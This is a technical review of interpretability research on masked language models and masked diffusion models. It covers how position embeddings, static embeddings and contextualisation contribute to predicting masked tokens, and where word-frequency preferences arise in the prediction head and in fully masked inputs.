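| Whole change (C − M) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 0.4 |

In BERT, positions account for most of the gain. They contribute a log odds ratio of up to about 10, whether the experimenter adds them before or after the source's identity. Identity contributes up to about 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12, and contextualisation of the source contributes at most about 0.1, which raises the odds by about 11%.

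The balance differs in RoBERTa, where the identity of the source adds as much as about 5, more than positions do, and contextualisation then takes away up to 2. In DistilBERT, positions alone don't help and can roughly halve the target's odds. Once the source is visible, positions help for some relations and hurt for others. Nearly all of DistilBERT's gain therefore comes from identity, and contextualisation removes part of it. Kim and colleagues infer that DistilBERT's position embeddings are of a different kind from those of the other two models.

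Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that the gains come largely from static and position embeddings, though the mix of the two differs across the three models. When discussing the results in their 2022 preprint, they credited static embeddings alone with most of the gain. In the published article, they also credit position embeddings, which fits the charts for BERT much better.

Word associations in ordinary text plausibly explain the contribution of identity. Kim and colleagues point to a 2019 analysis by Futrell and colleagues, who found that grammatically linked words tend to be strongly associated. A static embedding learned from text can reflect these associations, so "according" can raise the probability of "to" without any information about the sentence it appeared in.

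The small contribution of contextualisation also weakens the explanation for function words. If BERT's function words predict their neighbours well because their vectors have room for context, the advantage should appear in C − SP. But C − SP reaches only about 0.1, while total scores for function-word pairs reach about 14. The advantage must come almost entirely from positions and static embeddings, or from the targets themselves. Content words are rarer than function words, so as targets they usually start from a lower prior and have more room to rise.

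Other evidence also suggests that position strongly affects BERT's hidden states for masked tokens. In *From BERT's Point of View*, Schuster and Hegelich (2022) masked one token at a time in ordinary text and collected the hidden states at the masked positions. These tokens all entered the model as [MASK], so differences between their states had to come from position and context. They then reduced the states to their main clusters and directions of variation, and trained small networks to predict these from simplified information about the sentence.

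One network received only the number of tokens on either side of the mask. A second also received the part of speech of each surrounding token, in order. Across four datasets and two models, BERT-base and DeBERTa-base, the second network explained more of the variation along the main directions, scoring 0.40 higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. It led by 0.26 on the clusters. The position-only network still achieved a large share of the second network's performance in many settings.

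Schuster and Hegelich used normal sentences with their position embeddings in place, so their result doesn't depend on an unfamiliar input. However, a feature can account for much of the variation in the states without much affecting the predicted word, so their finding supports the claim that position is prominent in BERT, but not a tenfold logarithmic gain. Heavy masking may also exaggerate the role of position, since *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) reports that the need for word order rises with the number of masked words.

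### Contractions and fixed pairs

Averages near zero can hide large effects in both directions, so Kim and colleagues examined by hand the pairs that contextualisation affected most. Of the 100 pairs it helped most in each model, 52 in BERT and 80 in DistilBERT had an apostrophe as the target and a short fragment such as "m", "t" or "re" as the source.

These tokenizers split "wasn't" into "wasn", an apostrophe and "t". On its own, "t" could be an initial, a label in a list or part of "t-shirt", so its static embedding is a weak clue to the token before it. Its stored states come from a sentence in which it followed an apostrophe, so they can record that it belongs to a contraction. This should make the model more likely to predict an apostrophe just before it.

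Kim and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in RoBERTa, possibly because its tokenizer usually keeps the apostrophe and the following letters together as one token. When the source is "'t", the model has no separate apostrophe to predict. The difference between the models could therefore reflect how they split text rather than how they use context.

Contextualisation often did the most harm when the source and target formed a fixed pair. Examples include "according" as a clue to "to", "United" to "States", "prix" to "grand", and the fragment "##ritan" to "pu". In these cases the source alone makes the target easy to guess, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the added context dilutes this signal.

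One possible mechanism is that a hidden state gradually keeps less of the word itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports how well classifiers trained on a word's hidden states could identify its dictionary form. For BERT-large, the score fell from 0.920 at the input to 0.677 at the last layer, while the score for grammatical endings stayed above 0.94 throughout. If the states of "according" come to hold more about the rest of the sentence and less about "according", they become a worse clue to "to". But in SP the word also passes through every layer, though it is surrounded by masks. The classifier results would explain the harm only if a word's identity fades faster among real words than among masks, and they don't test that.

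The method of choosing examples also favours fixed pairs. If the researchers ranked pairs by the change in probability, the largest losses had to occur where the source was a strong clue, because a target with a probability of 0.001 could lose no more than 0.001. Ranking by log odds would also favour such pairs, because log odds magnify changes near certainty.

A hundred pairs are also a tiny part of the data, which contained about 3.8 million pairs if the sentences averaged 20 tokens. The hand-checked cases show what contextualisation can do at the extremes, but they don't explain why it lowered the average in RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

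### Whether the transplant hides the value of context

Because the transplant may add noise, Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that contextualisation harms the models. They had rejected that conclusion outright in the preprint because earlier research had found contextual vectors much better than static ones.

The negative averages somewhat support the suspicion of noise. A perfect predictor can't do worse on average with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. In C, the source enters with the same embeddings as in SP, and its later states could add information about the sentence. A loss of up to 2 in RoBERTa therefore means that the later states had lost useful information about the source, or that the masked positions couldn't use what they received. A lack of context in the states can't explain the loss by itself, since it would give a difference of about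 zero.

This reasoning doesn't prove that the transplant is the cause, because a real model predicts imperfectly and might also use contextualised states poorly in an ordinary sentence. But the result is weak evidence about what the states contain, particularly in RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

M, MP, S and SP don't use stored states, so noise from transplanting those states can't have created the gains from position and identity, but it could have hidden a gain from context. The finding that a static embedding and positions are enough to raise the target's probability is therefore much more reliable than the finding that contextualisation adds little.

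Kim and colleagues propose an alternative that masks only the target. The model would read "my dog is [MASK]" using the states of "dog" stored from the full sentence, "my dog is hairy". The natural comparison is an ordinary run on "my dog is [MASK]". "Dog" has the same neighbours in both runs, except that its stored states were computed with "hairy" visible. The difference between the runs would therefore measure how much information those states contain about the target itself.

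That would be a cleaner test of whether a token's states contain its neighbours' identities. It couldn't replace C − SP, however, because "dog" would draw on "my" and "is" in both runs, leaving no source without context for comparison. A positive result would show that the states contain the target's identity and that the model can use it in a familiar setting, but not how much of an ordinary prediction comes from contextualisation.

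### Whether BERT's baseline is a word-frequency prior

BERT's average gain of 7 to 10 multiplies the odds of the target by between 1,100 and 22,000, with only one word visible. A gain this large means that either the visible word and the positions are very informative or the baseline is very poor. Kim and colleagues expect the baseline to reflect a general preference such as word frequency, but they don't report a comparison with actual frequencies. The check that follows is an inference from their published figures and other researchers' measurements of text.

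A predictor that uses only token frequencies gives common tokens a fairly high probability and rare ones a very low one. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (by Jeonghoon Kim, 2025, a different Kim) provides figures for estimating the average log probability that such a predictor gives the correct token. With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, coding 45.97 billion bytes of web text by token frequency alone takes 10.43 billion bytes. The study also gives about 7.5 billion tokens for 40 billion characters, or 5.3 characters per token, so the text has about 8.6 billion tokens. The code therefore uses about 9.7 bits per token, which is an average log probability of about −6.7 in natural logarithms.

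The average log probability is therefore about −6.7, or a typical probability of about 1 in 800. For probabilities this small, log odds are almost the same as log probabilities. If BERT's baseline were this good, a gain of 7 would raise the average log odds to 0.3, a probability of 0.57, and a gain of 10 would raise them to 3.3, a probability of 0.96. The model would then rank the target first very often.

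The top-ten rate rules this out in practice. BERT left the target outside its top ten in 77.9% of cases, even with input C. A token outside the top ten can't have a probability above 1/11, because at least ten others are as probable, so its log odds are at most −2.30. Suppose that every one of these targets reached that limit and that the other 22.1% all had a probability of 0.9, with log odds of 2.20. The average would be

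0.221 × 2.20 + 0.779 × (−2.30) = −1.31.

Subtracting even the smallest gain, 7, leaves a baseline of −8.3. This is 1.6 below the frequency-only predictor, so the typical odds of the correct token would be about a fifth of what token counts alone could give. Because M gives the same list of probabilities for every gap, this shortfall is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true token frequencies from BERT's list.

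These assumptions are very generous to the baseline. If the targets in the top ten had a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0.001, the average under C would be −5.6 and the baseline about −12.6. BERT without positions would then do worse than a predictor that ignores word frequency and gives all 30,000 tokens the same probability, which would score −10.3.

The estimate depends on the text and the unit. Nikkarinen and colleagues measured 8.34 per word for their best frequency model of English Wikipedia, which had to allow for words it had never seen. With that figure, the generous version of the calculation would leave no gap. But the estimate of 6.7 is the closer match for BERT, because BERT predicts tokens from a closed vocabulary and splits rare words into more common pieces.

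DistilBERT gives another reason to doubt the baseline. It uses the same vocabulary as the uncased BERT model, so a true frequency prior for the same sentences would be practically identical in both. Yet BERT's gain is at least 7, while DistilBERT's is below 1. If their baselines were equal, BERT's typical odds for the target under C would have to be hundreds of times higher than DistilBERT's. BERT's top-ten rate is 22.1% against DistilBERT's 8.2%, a much smaller difference. A more likely explanation for the gap in gains is that BERT's baseline is unusually bad.

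An unfamiliar input could easily cause this. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) contrasts BERT-like models, which train at a fixed masking rate, with diffusion models, which train on all possible patterns of masks. Diffusion training rewards good predictions when almost everything is hidden, which fits the diffusion model's fallback on common tokens far from the prompt. BERT's training hardly rewards such predictions, and BERT never trained without position embeddings. Even if models generally learn token frequencies, a finished model won't necessarily have a good baseline. The four language models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) approached raw token frequencies early in training but later moved away from them.

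So M in BERT probably mixes a preference for some tokens with a malfunction on an input the model can't handle. The apparent dominance of positions in BERT is the result most exposed to this problem, because it is measured against inputs without position embeddings. The gain from word identity when positions are present, up to about 2.5, doesn't use M.

A researcher could easily check this directly by comparing BERT's list of probabilities under M with the token counts in the same 10,000 sentences, then repeating the comparison with the same position embedding at every place instead of none. If the second list were much closer to the counts, the missing position embeddings would account for much of the 7 to 10.

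### Later work

Nobody appears to have replicated or reused reconstruction probing in 2025 or 2026. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025), a study of phrases such as "day by day", cites Kim and colleagues' article but doesn't appear to test its result. It remains unknown whether the division between position, identity and contextualisation holds in newer masked encoders.

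A related experiment in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (October 2026) compares a model that fills in masked text with a predictor based on token frequencies alone, a comparison that reconstruction probing lacks. The model's mean squared error was lower by 13.16% on simple stories, 5.19% on Wikipedia text and 3.95% on news, averaged over many settings. In one setting with half the tokens masked, shuffling the tokens within each passage kept the frequencies the same but cut the improvement to 0.0042% or less, so almost all of the model's advantage there depended on local word order.

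The same work also tested a masked diffusion model. In a smaller setting, even after 12,000 updates of training on this task, the model had a higher error on the Wikipedia and news texts than the frequency predictor, which uses only token counts.

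## Word frequency in the prediction head and in fully masked inputs

BERT's weak baseline in reconstruction probing raises the question of where, if anywhere, a masked language model stores word frequencies. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that one short vector in the last part of the model shifts every prediction towards common words.

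### The three biases in BERT's head

A bias is a set of learned numbers that a network adds at some step whatever the input. BERT's prediction head has three. It takes the final hidden state x at a masked position and computes

x′ = GELU(x W_FC + b_FC)

g = γ ⊙ (x′ − m) / s

score of token i = (g + b_LN) · w_i + b_last,i

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the first line, the head multiplies x by a weight matrix, W_FC, and adds the first bias. GELU then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. The second line is most of a step called layer normalisation: the head subtracts the mean m of the numbers in x′, divides by their standard deviation s, and multiplies each result by its own learned scale in γ. The step ends by adding the second bias, b_LN. The head then multiplies the result by w_i, the static embedding of token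 i, and adds the third bias, b_last.

Multiplying out the last line gives g · w_i + b_LN · w_i + b_last,i. Only the first term depends on the sentence. The other two are fixed for each token, so b_LN and b_last change a token's score by the same amount in every sentence. The effect of b_FC can vary from sentence to sentence, because GELU and the normalisation are applied after it.

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, let g be (2, 0) and b_LN be (0, 2), and let the embeddings be (0.5, 1) for "the" and (1.5, −0.5) for "hairy". The sentence contributes 1 to the score of "the" and 3 to that of "hairy". The bias adds 2 to the score of "the" and subtracts 1 from that of "hairy", so "the" scores 3 and "hairy" scores 2, although "hairy" would score higher without the bias. This bias multiplies the odds of "the" against "hairy" by *e*³, or about 20, in every sentence.

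One would expect the word frequencies to be in b_last, because it has a separate number for every token in the vocabulary and could hold any list of frequencies exactly. Engineers also often set the last bias of a classifier to the class frequencies before training. In BERT-base, b_LN has only 768 numbers, and it affects a token's score only through that token's embedding.

### What changes without each bias

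Kobayashi and colleagues took 5,000 sequences from the test portion of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and masked tokens at BERT's usual training rate. They averaged BERT's predictions over all the masked positions, with the complete head and with each bias removed in turn. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each average and the token frequencies in the model's training text. They did the same for GPT-2, a next-word model whose head has only one of these biases, b_LN.

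| Model | Complete head | Without b_LN | Without b_FC | Without b_last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – |

Without b_LN, both BERT models gave rare tokens more probability and common tokens less. Removing either of the other biases had a similar but much weaker effect, raising the divergence by 0.03 at most. Removing b_LN is a cleaner ablation than leaving out position embeddings, because no later layer has to process an unfamiliar vector. After that point, the model only multiplies by the embeddings, adds b_last and applies the softmax.

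The rise in divergence when b_LN is missing is evidence of a built-in preference for common words. The low divergence of the complete head doesn't show such a preference, because a model that gave every word its true probability in every context would match the word frequencies on average even without one, since common words fit more gaps. Part of the 0.20 may also come from the difference between web pages and the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on.

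A uniform distribution over all 30,000 tokens would differ from typical token frequencies by about 3.6, using the earlier estimates of −10.3 and −6.7 for the two average log probabilities. So even without b_LN, BERT's average predictions stay far from uniform. Most of the sentence is visible in the test, and a sentence that favours "hairy" over "the" by a factor of 10,000 will outweigh a fixed factor of 20 favouring "the". The bias should matter more where context is weak, but the test didn't cover such inputs.

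### One direction for frequency

Because b_LN acts through the embeddings, they must encode word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked all tokens by b_LN · w_i and compared this ranking with the one by corpus frequency. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.84 in BERT-base and 0.74 in BERT-large. Common tokens thus tend to lie further along the direction of b_LN than rare ones, just as "the" lies further along the second coordinate than "hairy" in the example.

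A rank correlation does not measure the size of the effect. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "hairy", an exact frequency bias would separate their scores by ln 1,000, or 6.9. A bias half as large would favour "the" only 32-fold but give the same ranking. In GPT-2, the correlation is higher in the xl model (0.70) than in the medium model (0.43), yet removing b_LN adds only 0.03 to the divergence in the xl model, compared with 0.20 in the medium model.

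The shared direction also partly explains why BERT's embeddings point in similar directions. When the researchers removed it from every embedding in BERT-base, the average cosine between pairs of tokens fell from 0.15 to 0.09. (The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

They also measured the angle between b_LN and the hidden states just before the head adds b_LN. The mean absolute cosine in BERT-base was 0.08, so the states are almost at right angles to the frequency direction. They conclude that the frequency bias is absent from the hidden states before the prediction head.

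The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Random vectors of 768 numbers would have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.03, so 0.08 is small but above chance. A state of length 50 with a cosine of 0.08 has a component of 4 along the bias, which would have as much effect as a bias of length 4, and the article doesn't give the lengths. The formula also places this measurement inside the head, after W_FC and the normalisation, and those steps could have removed frequency information that the last layer supplied. Frequency could also affect the scores through other directions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the hidden states simply duplicate what b_LN adds.

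Kobayashi and colleagues note that they didn't test the weights W_FC and γ. These weights could also favour common words, perhaps only in sentences with little information, and studying only the biases would not reveal this effect. The researchers also didn't test RoBERTa or DistilBERT, and they used the cased versions of BERT, whereas Kim and colleagues used an uncased one.

Two further experiments on GPT-2 support their reading of b_LN. After the small model was trained further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between b_LN · w_i and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

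In the other experiment, they weakened the bias b_LN while GPT-2 generated text. With the bias at half strength, the large model used more varied phrases, and its perplexity on human text rose only from 12.7 to 12.9. Removing the bias from the small model raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9. Frequency is therefore fairly separable from other learned information in the large model, but not in the small one. The benefit depended on excluding improbable words when choosing each next word. Without that filter, weakening the bias made the text less like human writing.

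### Three quantities called a prior

Corpus frequency, the head's bias and the output on an all-mask input can each be taken for a model's "prior" over words, but they may differ. Corpus frequency is a count of tokens in a text and doesn't involve a model. The head's bias, b_LN · w_i + b_last,i, is the part of each word's score that is the same in every sentence, and it depends only on the model's parameters. The output on an all-mask input is a prediction the model makes by passing [MASK] vectors through every layer. Kim and colleagues compute this output without position embeddings and subtract it as the lexical prior.

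The correlations of 0.84 and 0.74 are rank correlations, so they show only that the bias and corpus frequency order words similarly. The head adds the bias to every prediction, including those for a fully masked input. A row of masks also contributes its own term g · w_i, as a real sentence does, because the normalised vector has a length of √768, or about 28, before γ rescales it, whatever the input. Nothing in the formula prevents this term from favouring common or rare words.

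For BERT, corpus frequency and the all-mask output seem only weakly connected, since the estimate from Kim and colleagues' figures puts this baseline below a predictor that uses token counts alone. If their model's head also adds a sensible frequency bias, the term from the masks must be pulling the predictions away from it. Comparing the softmax of the same model's bias terms with its all-mask output and the token counts would test this, and would require only a single run on masks.

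BERT's output under heavy masking isn't meaningless, however. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) describes scoring 1,000 texts with BERT-base and a masked diffusion model, starting with every token masked and revealing tokens until only one was hidden. For every text, BERT gave different scores to at least some of the arrangements. If it had broken down completely, it would have given them all the same score. The paper claims that BERT's probabilities are usable under such masking, but not that they are accurate.

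### What a masked diffusion model predicts first

Masked diffusion models generate text by gradually filling in a row of masks, so fully masked inputs are part of their normal use. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes their training as the same as BERT's except that the masking rate is randomised. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) reports that these models have grown from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters.

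If the masking rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of masks from none to all is equally likely, so a sequence of 128 tokens is fully masked on average once in 129 times. The usual training loss also divides the summed error by the masking rate, which gives a fully masked sequence about as much weight as one with a single masked token.

*On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* gives the theoretical reason to expect word frequencies from such a model. The less the visible tokens reveal about a hidden one, the closer its best possible prediction comes to its overall frequency:

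p(token | visible tokens) → p(token)

as the information that the visible tokens carry about it goes to zero. The paper calls the result "frequency collapse". In the main example from its 128-mask experiment, the question for LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was whether brain cells can move over long distances. The first three masks received confident predictions such as "Yes" and "brain", but by positions 12 to 29 the drift to words like "the" and punctuation had set in.

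*Why mask diffusion does not work* measured this decline in LLaDA, using 100 questions from each of four groups (simple questions, mathematics, nonsense, and the humanities and arts). On average, the highest probability at each masked position fell steeply over the first 15 or so masks in all four groups, then rose towards the end as the end-of-text marker became likely. In one table, the top predictions begin with "I plays the have role in" and continue with "the", "and" and then dozens of commas.

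The flattening has a simple cause. To predict the tenth word of an answer, the model has to average over everything the first nine words might be:

P(T_n | prompt) = Σ P(T_n | T_1 … T_{n−1}, prompt) × P(T_1 … T_{n−1} | prompt)

where T_n is the n-th token and the sum runs over all possible earlier tokens. Different beginnings call for different tenth words, so their probabilities spread out. A comma fits after many beginnings and keeps a fair share. From this formula, the paper derives an upper limit for the top probability. With its chosen settings the limit starts at 0.70 and approaches 0.32, while LLaDA's averages usually settled lower. The proof assumes that changing the preceding token always changes the most likely next one, which the paper itself calls a strong assumption.

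It also assumes that a mask carries no information beyond its position, which is not true of real models. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that adding extra masks makes LLaDA's answers worse and changes its confidence. Further training made the model more robust to extra masks but slightly reduced its performance. A prior measured from a masked sequence can therefore depend on how many masks the experimenter used.

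These experiments also differ from the all-mask input without positions, because the question stays visible and LLaDA receives position information. Only the distant masks come close to having no context. Even there, predictions of the end-of-text marker reflect the layout of the training data, where the marker often fills the unused space after an answer. There is good evidence that LLaDA's predictions drift towards common tokens, and *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* describes the same pattern in Dream-7B, another open model. But neither paper compares the predictions with token counts, so how closely they match corpus frequency is unknown.

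### Correcting for frequency and position

Dream-7B's developers changed the training loss to weight each masked token according to its distance from the nearest visible token. Masks with visible neighbours count for more than masks deep inside a masked stretch. Training therefore puts less weight on predictions where the model can do little better than rely on word frequency.

Another method removes a masked baseline from the prediction itself. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, run the model once with the prompt visible and once with every token of the prompt masked. If p is a token's probability in the first run and q its probability in the second, they use a new probability proportional to

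p^(1+w) / q^w

where w sets the strength of the correction. In logarithms, this is ln p + w (ln p − ln q), so a token gains according to how much the prompt has raised its probability. Reconstruction probing measures a similar difference, but here it changes the answer. Suppose that the prompt raises "brain" from 0.0002 to 0.02, while "the" goes from 0.06 to 0.05. With w = 1, the corrected values are 2 for "brain" and about 0.04 for "the" before rescaling, so "brain" overtakes "the".

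The correction improved results on all eight language tasks that Nie and colleagues tested, without additional training. Accuracy rose from 36.00% to 40.99% on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and from 27.00% to 34.20% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it rose by only 0.05 points. Because q includes the effects of position and of any visible part of the answer, these gains can't be attributed to frequency alone.

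A later method changes only the order in which the model fills the gaps, not the words it predicts. Many masked diffusion models fill the gap with the most confident prediction first. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models*, found that this order favours both ends of the answer and tokens with little content. Spaces, punctuation and a few common words made up 41.7% of the tokens that the diffusion model generated, against 20.9% for the next-word model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When they counted all common function words, the difference was smaller, at 49.0% against 33.7%.

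Models can write differently for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that the order is the cause. In a more direct second experiment, the researchers intervened when LLaDA was about to fill a gap with one of these tokens. They rejected the choice with a set probability and made LLaDA pick a gap with a more informative prediction. The more often they did this, the more problems LLaDA solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

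They tested the role of position by placing a single visible token, such as a space or "the", a quarter or three quarters of the way through an otherwise masked answer. In 100 GSM8K problems, LLaDA began to fill gaps around this token as well as at both ends of the answer. So even an almost meaningless visible token raises the model's confidence nearby. *DiffuCoder* (2025) reports that diffusion models writing code in response to a prompt have a strong left-to-right tendency, which is also consistent with a preference for filling gaps next to visible text.

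Huang and colleagues correct for both tendencies with a priority score for each gap:

priority = e^(−λi) × (−ln f) × c

Here i is the gap's position, c is the probability of the model's top prediction, and f is that token's frequency in a 16-gigabyte sample of web text. λ controls how strongly the method favours gaps further to the left. A limit of 10 on the frequency factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating. The method is called UNCODE, but it appears as PC-Sampler in *Improving Sampling for Masked Diffusion Models via Information Gain* (2026).

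Suppose the top prediction for one gap is "the", with a probability of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.05, and the top prediction for another is "brain", with a probability of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.0001. Without the position factor, their priorities are 2.7 and 4.6, so "brain" comes first despite its lower probability. If "brain" is four places further right than "the" and λ is 0.25, its priority falls to 1.7, and "the" comes first.

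The researchers tested the method on seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming, science and planning. Their average scores, in percent, can be analyzed in the same two-by-two way as in reconstruction probing. The values for position alone can be calculated from the gains they report for adding frequency.

| Order of filling based on | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 33.6 | 34.6 |
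| Confidence and frequency | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Confidence and position | 40.4 | 42.0 |
| Confidence, frequency and position | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Position helps more than word frequency. In the first model, position adds 6.8 points alone and 7.8 when added to frequency, while frequency adds 1.3 alone and 2.3 when added to position. This is partly because the position factor is so strong: with λ at 0.25, a gap 20 places further right has its priority divided by about 150, which differences in word frequency can't normally offset.

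Much of UNCODE's lead in the average score comes from Sudoku. The best rival method fills the answer in blocks from left to right and averages 35.7 with the first model, 7.0 points less than UNCODE. It solves none of the Sudoku puzzles, where a left-to-right order is a poor strategy, while UNCODE solves 29.8%. Without Sudoku, the averages are 44.9 for UNCODE and 41.7 for the rival, and a strict left-to-right order with the frequency factor reaches 43.3. For Sudoku, the researchers had set λ to zero, which switches off the position factor. They chose λ separately for some tasks using correct answers, so part of UNCODE's advantage comes from knowing in advance which order suits the problem.

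## Masked language models trained without word positions

Kim and colleagues remove position embeddings from a model that is already trained, so their results mix the effect of losing position information with the effect of unfamiliar input. Training a model without positions from the start removes the second effect, because the weights adapt to the missing information. The model can learn to predict masked words from other clues in the visible words.

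Removing positions from a trained BERT measures how much that model depends on them, while training without positions measures how much they contribute that other clues can't replace. Ordinary BERT may rely heavily on positions even if a model trained without them does nearly as well, because ordinary BERT never had to learn a substitute. If the model trained without positions does badly, the cause may be the missing information or a failed training run.

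### An artificial language with known probabilities

In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau trained two small versions of BERT, one with learned position embeddings and one without. Both had three layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, and both were trained on 100,000 sentences of an artificial language that White and Cotterell released in 2021. The language's grammar generates each sentence from rules with fixed probabilities and includes agreement between words, like that between "dog" and "is" in English. The vocabulary has 1,261 words, and sentences average 12.5 words.

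Researchers can estimate the correct probabilities for a masked word in such a language. In English, nobody knows the true probability of "hairy" in "my dog is [MASK]", because any collection of text contains only a few of the possible completions. Lasri and colleagues used the grammar to list sentences with their probabilities until those probabilities added up to more than 0.75. They then masked words at each position and, for every remaining context, added up the probabilities of the completions.

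They made two versions of these true probabilities. In the ordered distribution, p_o, two contexts count as the same only if the same words stand in the same places. For the unordered distribution, p_u, they sorted the visible words of each context alphabetically, which merges all contexts that contain the same words.

An invented language with two sentences illustrates the difference. "Dogs chase cats" has a probability of 0.8 and "cats chase dogs" a probability of 0.2. If only "chase" and "cats" are visible, the missing word is "dogs" in either order, so p_o and p_u agree. If only "chase" is visible, p_o gives "dogs" 0.8 and "cats" 0.2 in the first gap. Without order, the two gaps are indistinguishable, and p_u gives each word 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_o from p_u is then

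0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

For each model, the researchers computed the divergence between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q as

D(p, q) = H(p, q) − H(p).

H(p, q) is the model's average loss when the answers follow p, and H(p) is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The difference is the part of the loss that better predictions could remove.

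With one masked word, p_o and p_u were close, and the two models performed similarly. As the number of masks rose, the two distributions moved apart. The model with positions stayed close to p_o, and the model without positions stayed close to p_u. This indicates that the model without positions learned about as much as its inputs allowed, so its poor fit to p_o comes from missing information rather than failed training.

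The model with positions moved away from p_u faster than the model without positions moved away from p_o. Lasri and colleagues attribute this to the asymmetry of the divergence. A model with positions gives almost no probability to words that never occur in a given order, and the divergence penalises these near-zero values heavily. A model without positions spreads its probability over all the orders and so avoids the largest penalties.

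### Why several masks are harder than one

The models' perplexities on unseen sentences show how large the effect is. The last row is the perplexity without positions divided by the perplexity with them.

| Masked words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With positions | 15.12 | 17.06 | 17.60 | 19.02 | 20.24 | 20.37 |
| Without positions | 20.14 | 41.93 | 55.45 | 70.64 | 93.58 | 107.46 |
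| Ratio | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The ratio grows almost in proportion to the number of masks. The model predicts the same probabilities for every mask, as it does with the reconstruction probing inputs without positions. Even a model that had identified six different missing words could therefore give them a probability of only 1/6 each on average, for a perplexity of 6.

In general, the best list of word probabilities for *k* indistinguishable gaps is the average of the best lists for each gap separately. This average gives a word at least 1/*k* of the probability it would have in its own gap, so confusing the gaps multiplies the perplexity by at most *k*. The increase reaches that maximum when no word fits more than one gap, as when one gap takes a noun and another a verb, and there is no increase when each word is as likely in one gap as in any other.

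This confusion can't explain the perplexity ratio of 1.3 for a single mask, where the model without positions lacks only the arrangement of the visible words. The increase is modest, though the two models are less alike by this measure than by the divergence.

The artificial language probably exaggerates how much word positions help a model predict missing words. With positions, perplexity rises only from 15 to 20 when six words are missing from a sentence of about twelve, so a gap's place in the sentence seems to mostly determine which words can fill it. The grammar has a fixed word order, and Lasri and colleagues make no claim about languages with freer word order.

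### Left-to-right models recover the missing positions

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison on natural English with much larger models in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained next-word models with 1.3 billion parameters and masked models based on RoBERTa-large, using excerpts from the Pile, a text collection. The table gives perplexities on unseen text. Sinusoidal embeddings are fixed vectors computed from the position by a formula, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between two tokens.

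| Position information | Next-word model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned embeddings | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal embeddings | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The next-word model performed almost as well without positions, and the result was similar on a second dataset, where its perplexity was 20.97 without positions and 20.42 with learned embeddings. The masked model's perplexity was 36 times as high without positions as with learned embeddings, and Haviv and colleagues conclude that its training failed to converge. The model may still have learned which words occur together. Its perplexity was 147, while the earlier estimate for a predictor that uses only token frequencies was around 800, although that estimate comes from different text and a different tokenizer.

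They attribute the contrast to causal attention, which prevents tokens in a next-word model from attending to later positions. The first token can attend to one vector and the tenth to ten, so a model that can somehow count these vectors can work out each token's position. In a masked model, every token attends to the whole sequence, so the count is the same at every position.

To check this, they trained a small classifier to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1023, from its hidden states in the next-word model without positions. The classifier did no better than chance on the first layer's output. Within four layers, the hidden states contained usable position information, and by the middle layers the predictions were about as accurate as those for a model with learned position embeddings. The model also used this information. When the researchers shuffled the words before a randomly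 chosen token, the average loss for that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so its typical probability fell by a factor of about 1,100.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out one way that the count could arise. In a newly initialised model, attention weights are nearly equal, so the output at position *m* is roughly the average of *m* random vectors. An average of more random vectors varies less. If *d* is the number of dimensions and σ the standard deviation of the initial weights, each component of the attention output has a variance of

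d²σ⁴ / m.

The variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 1% between positions 100 and 101. This could explain why Haviv and colleagues' classifier became less accurate later in the sequence. In a masked model, every position averages over all *L* tokens, so the variance is d²σ⁴/*L* everywhere.

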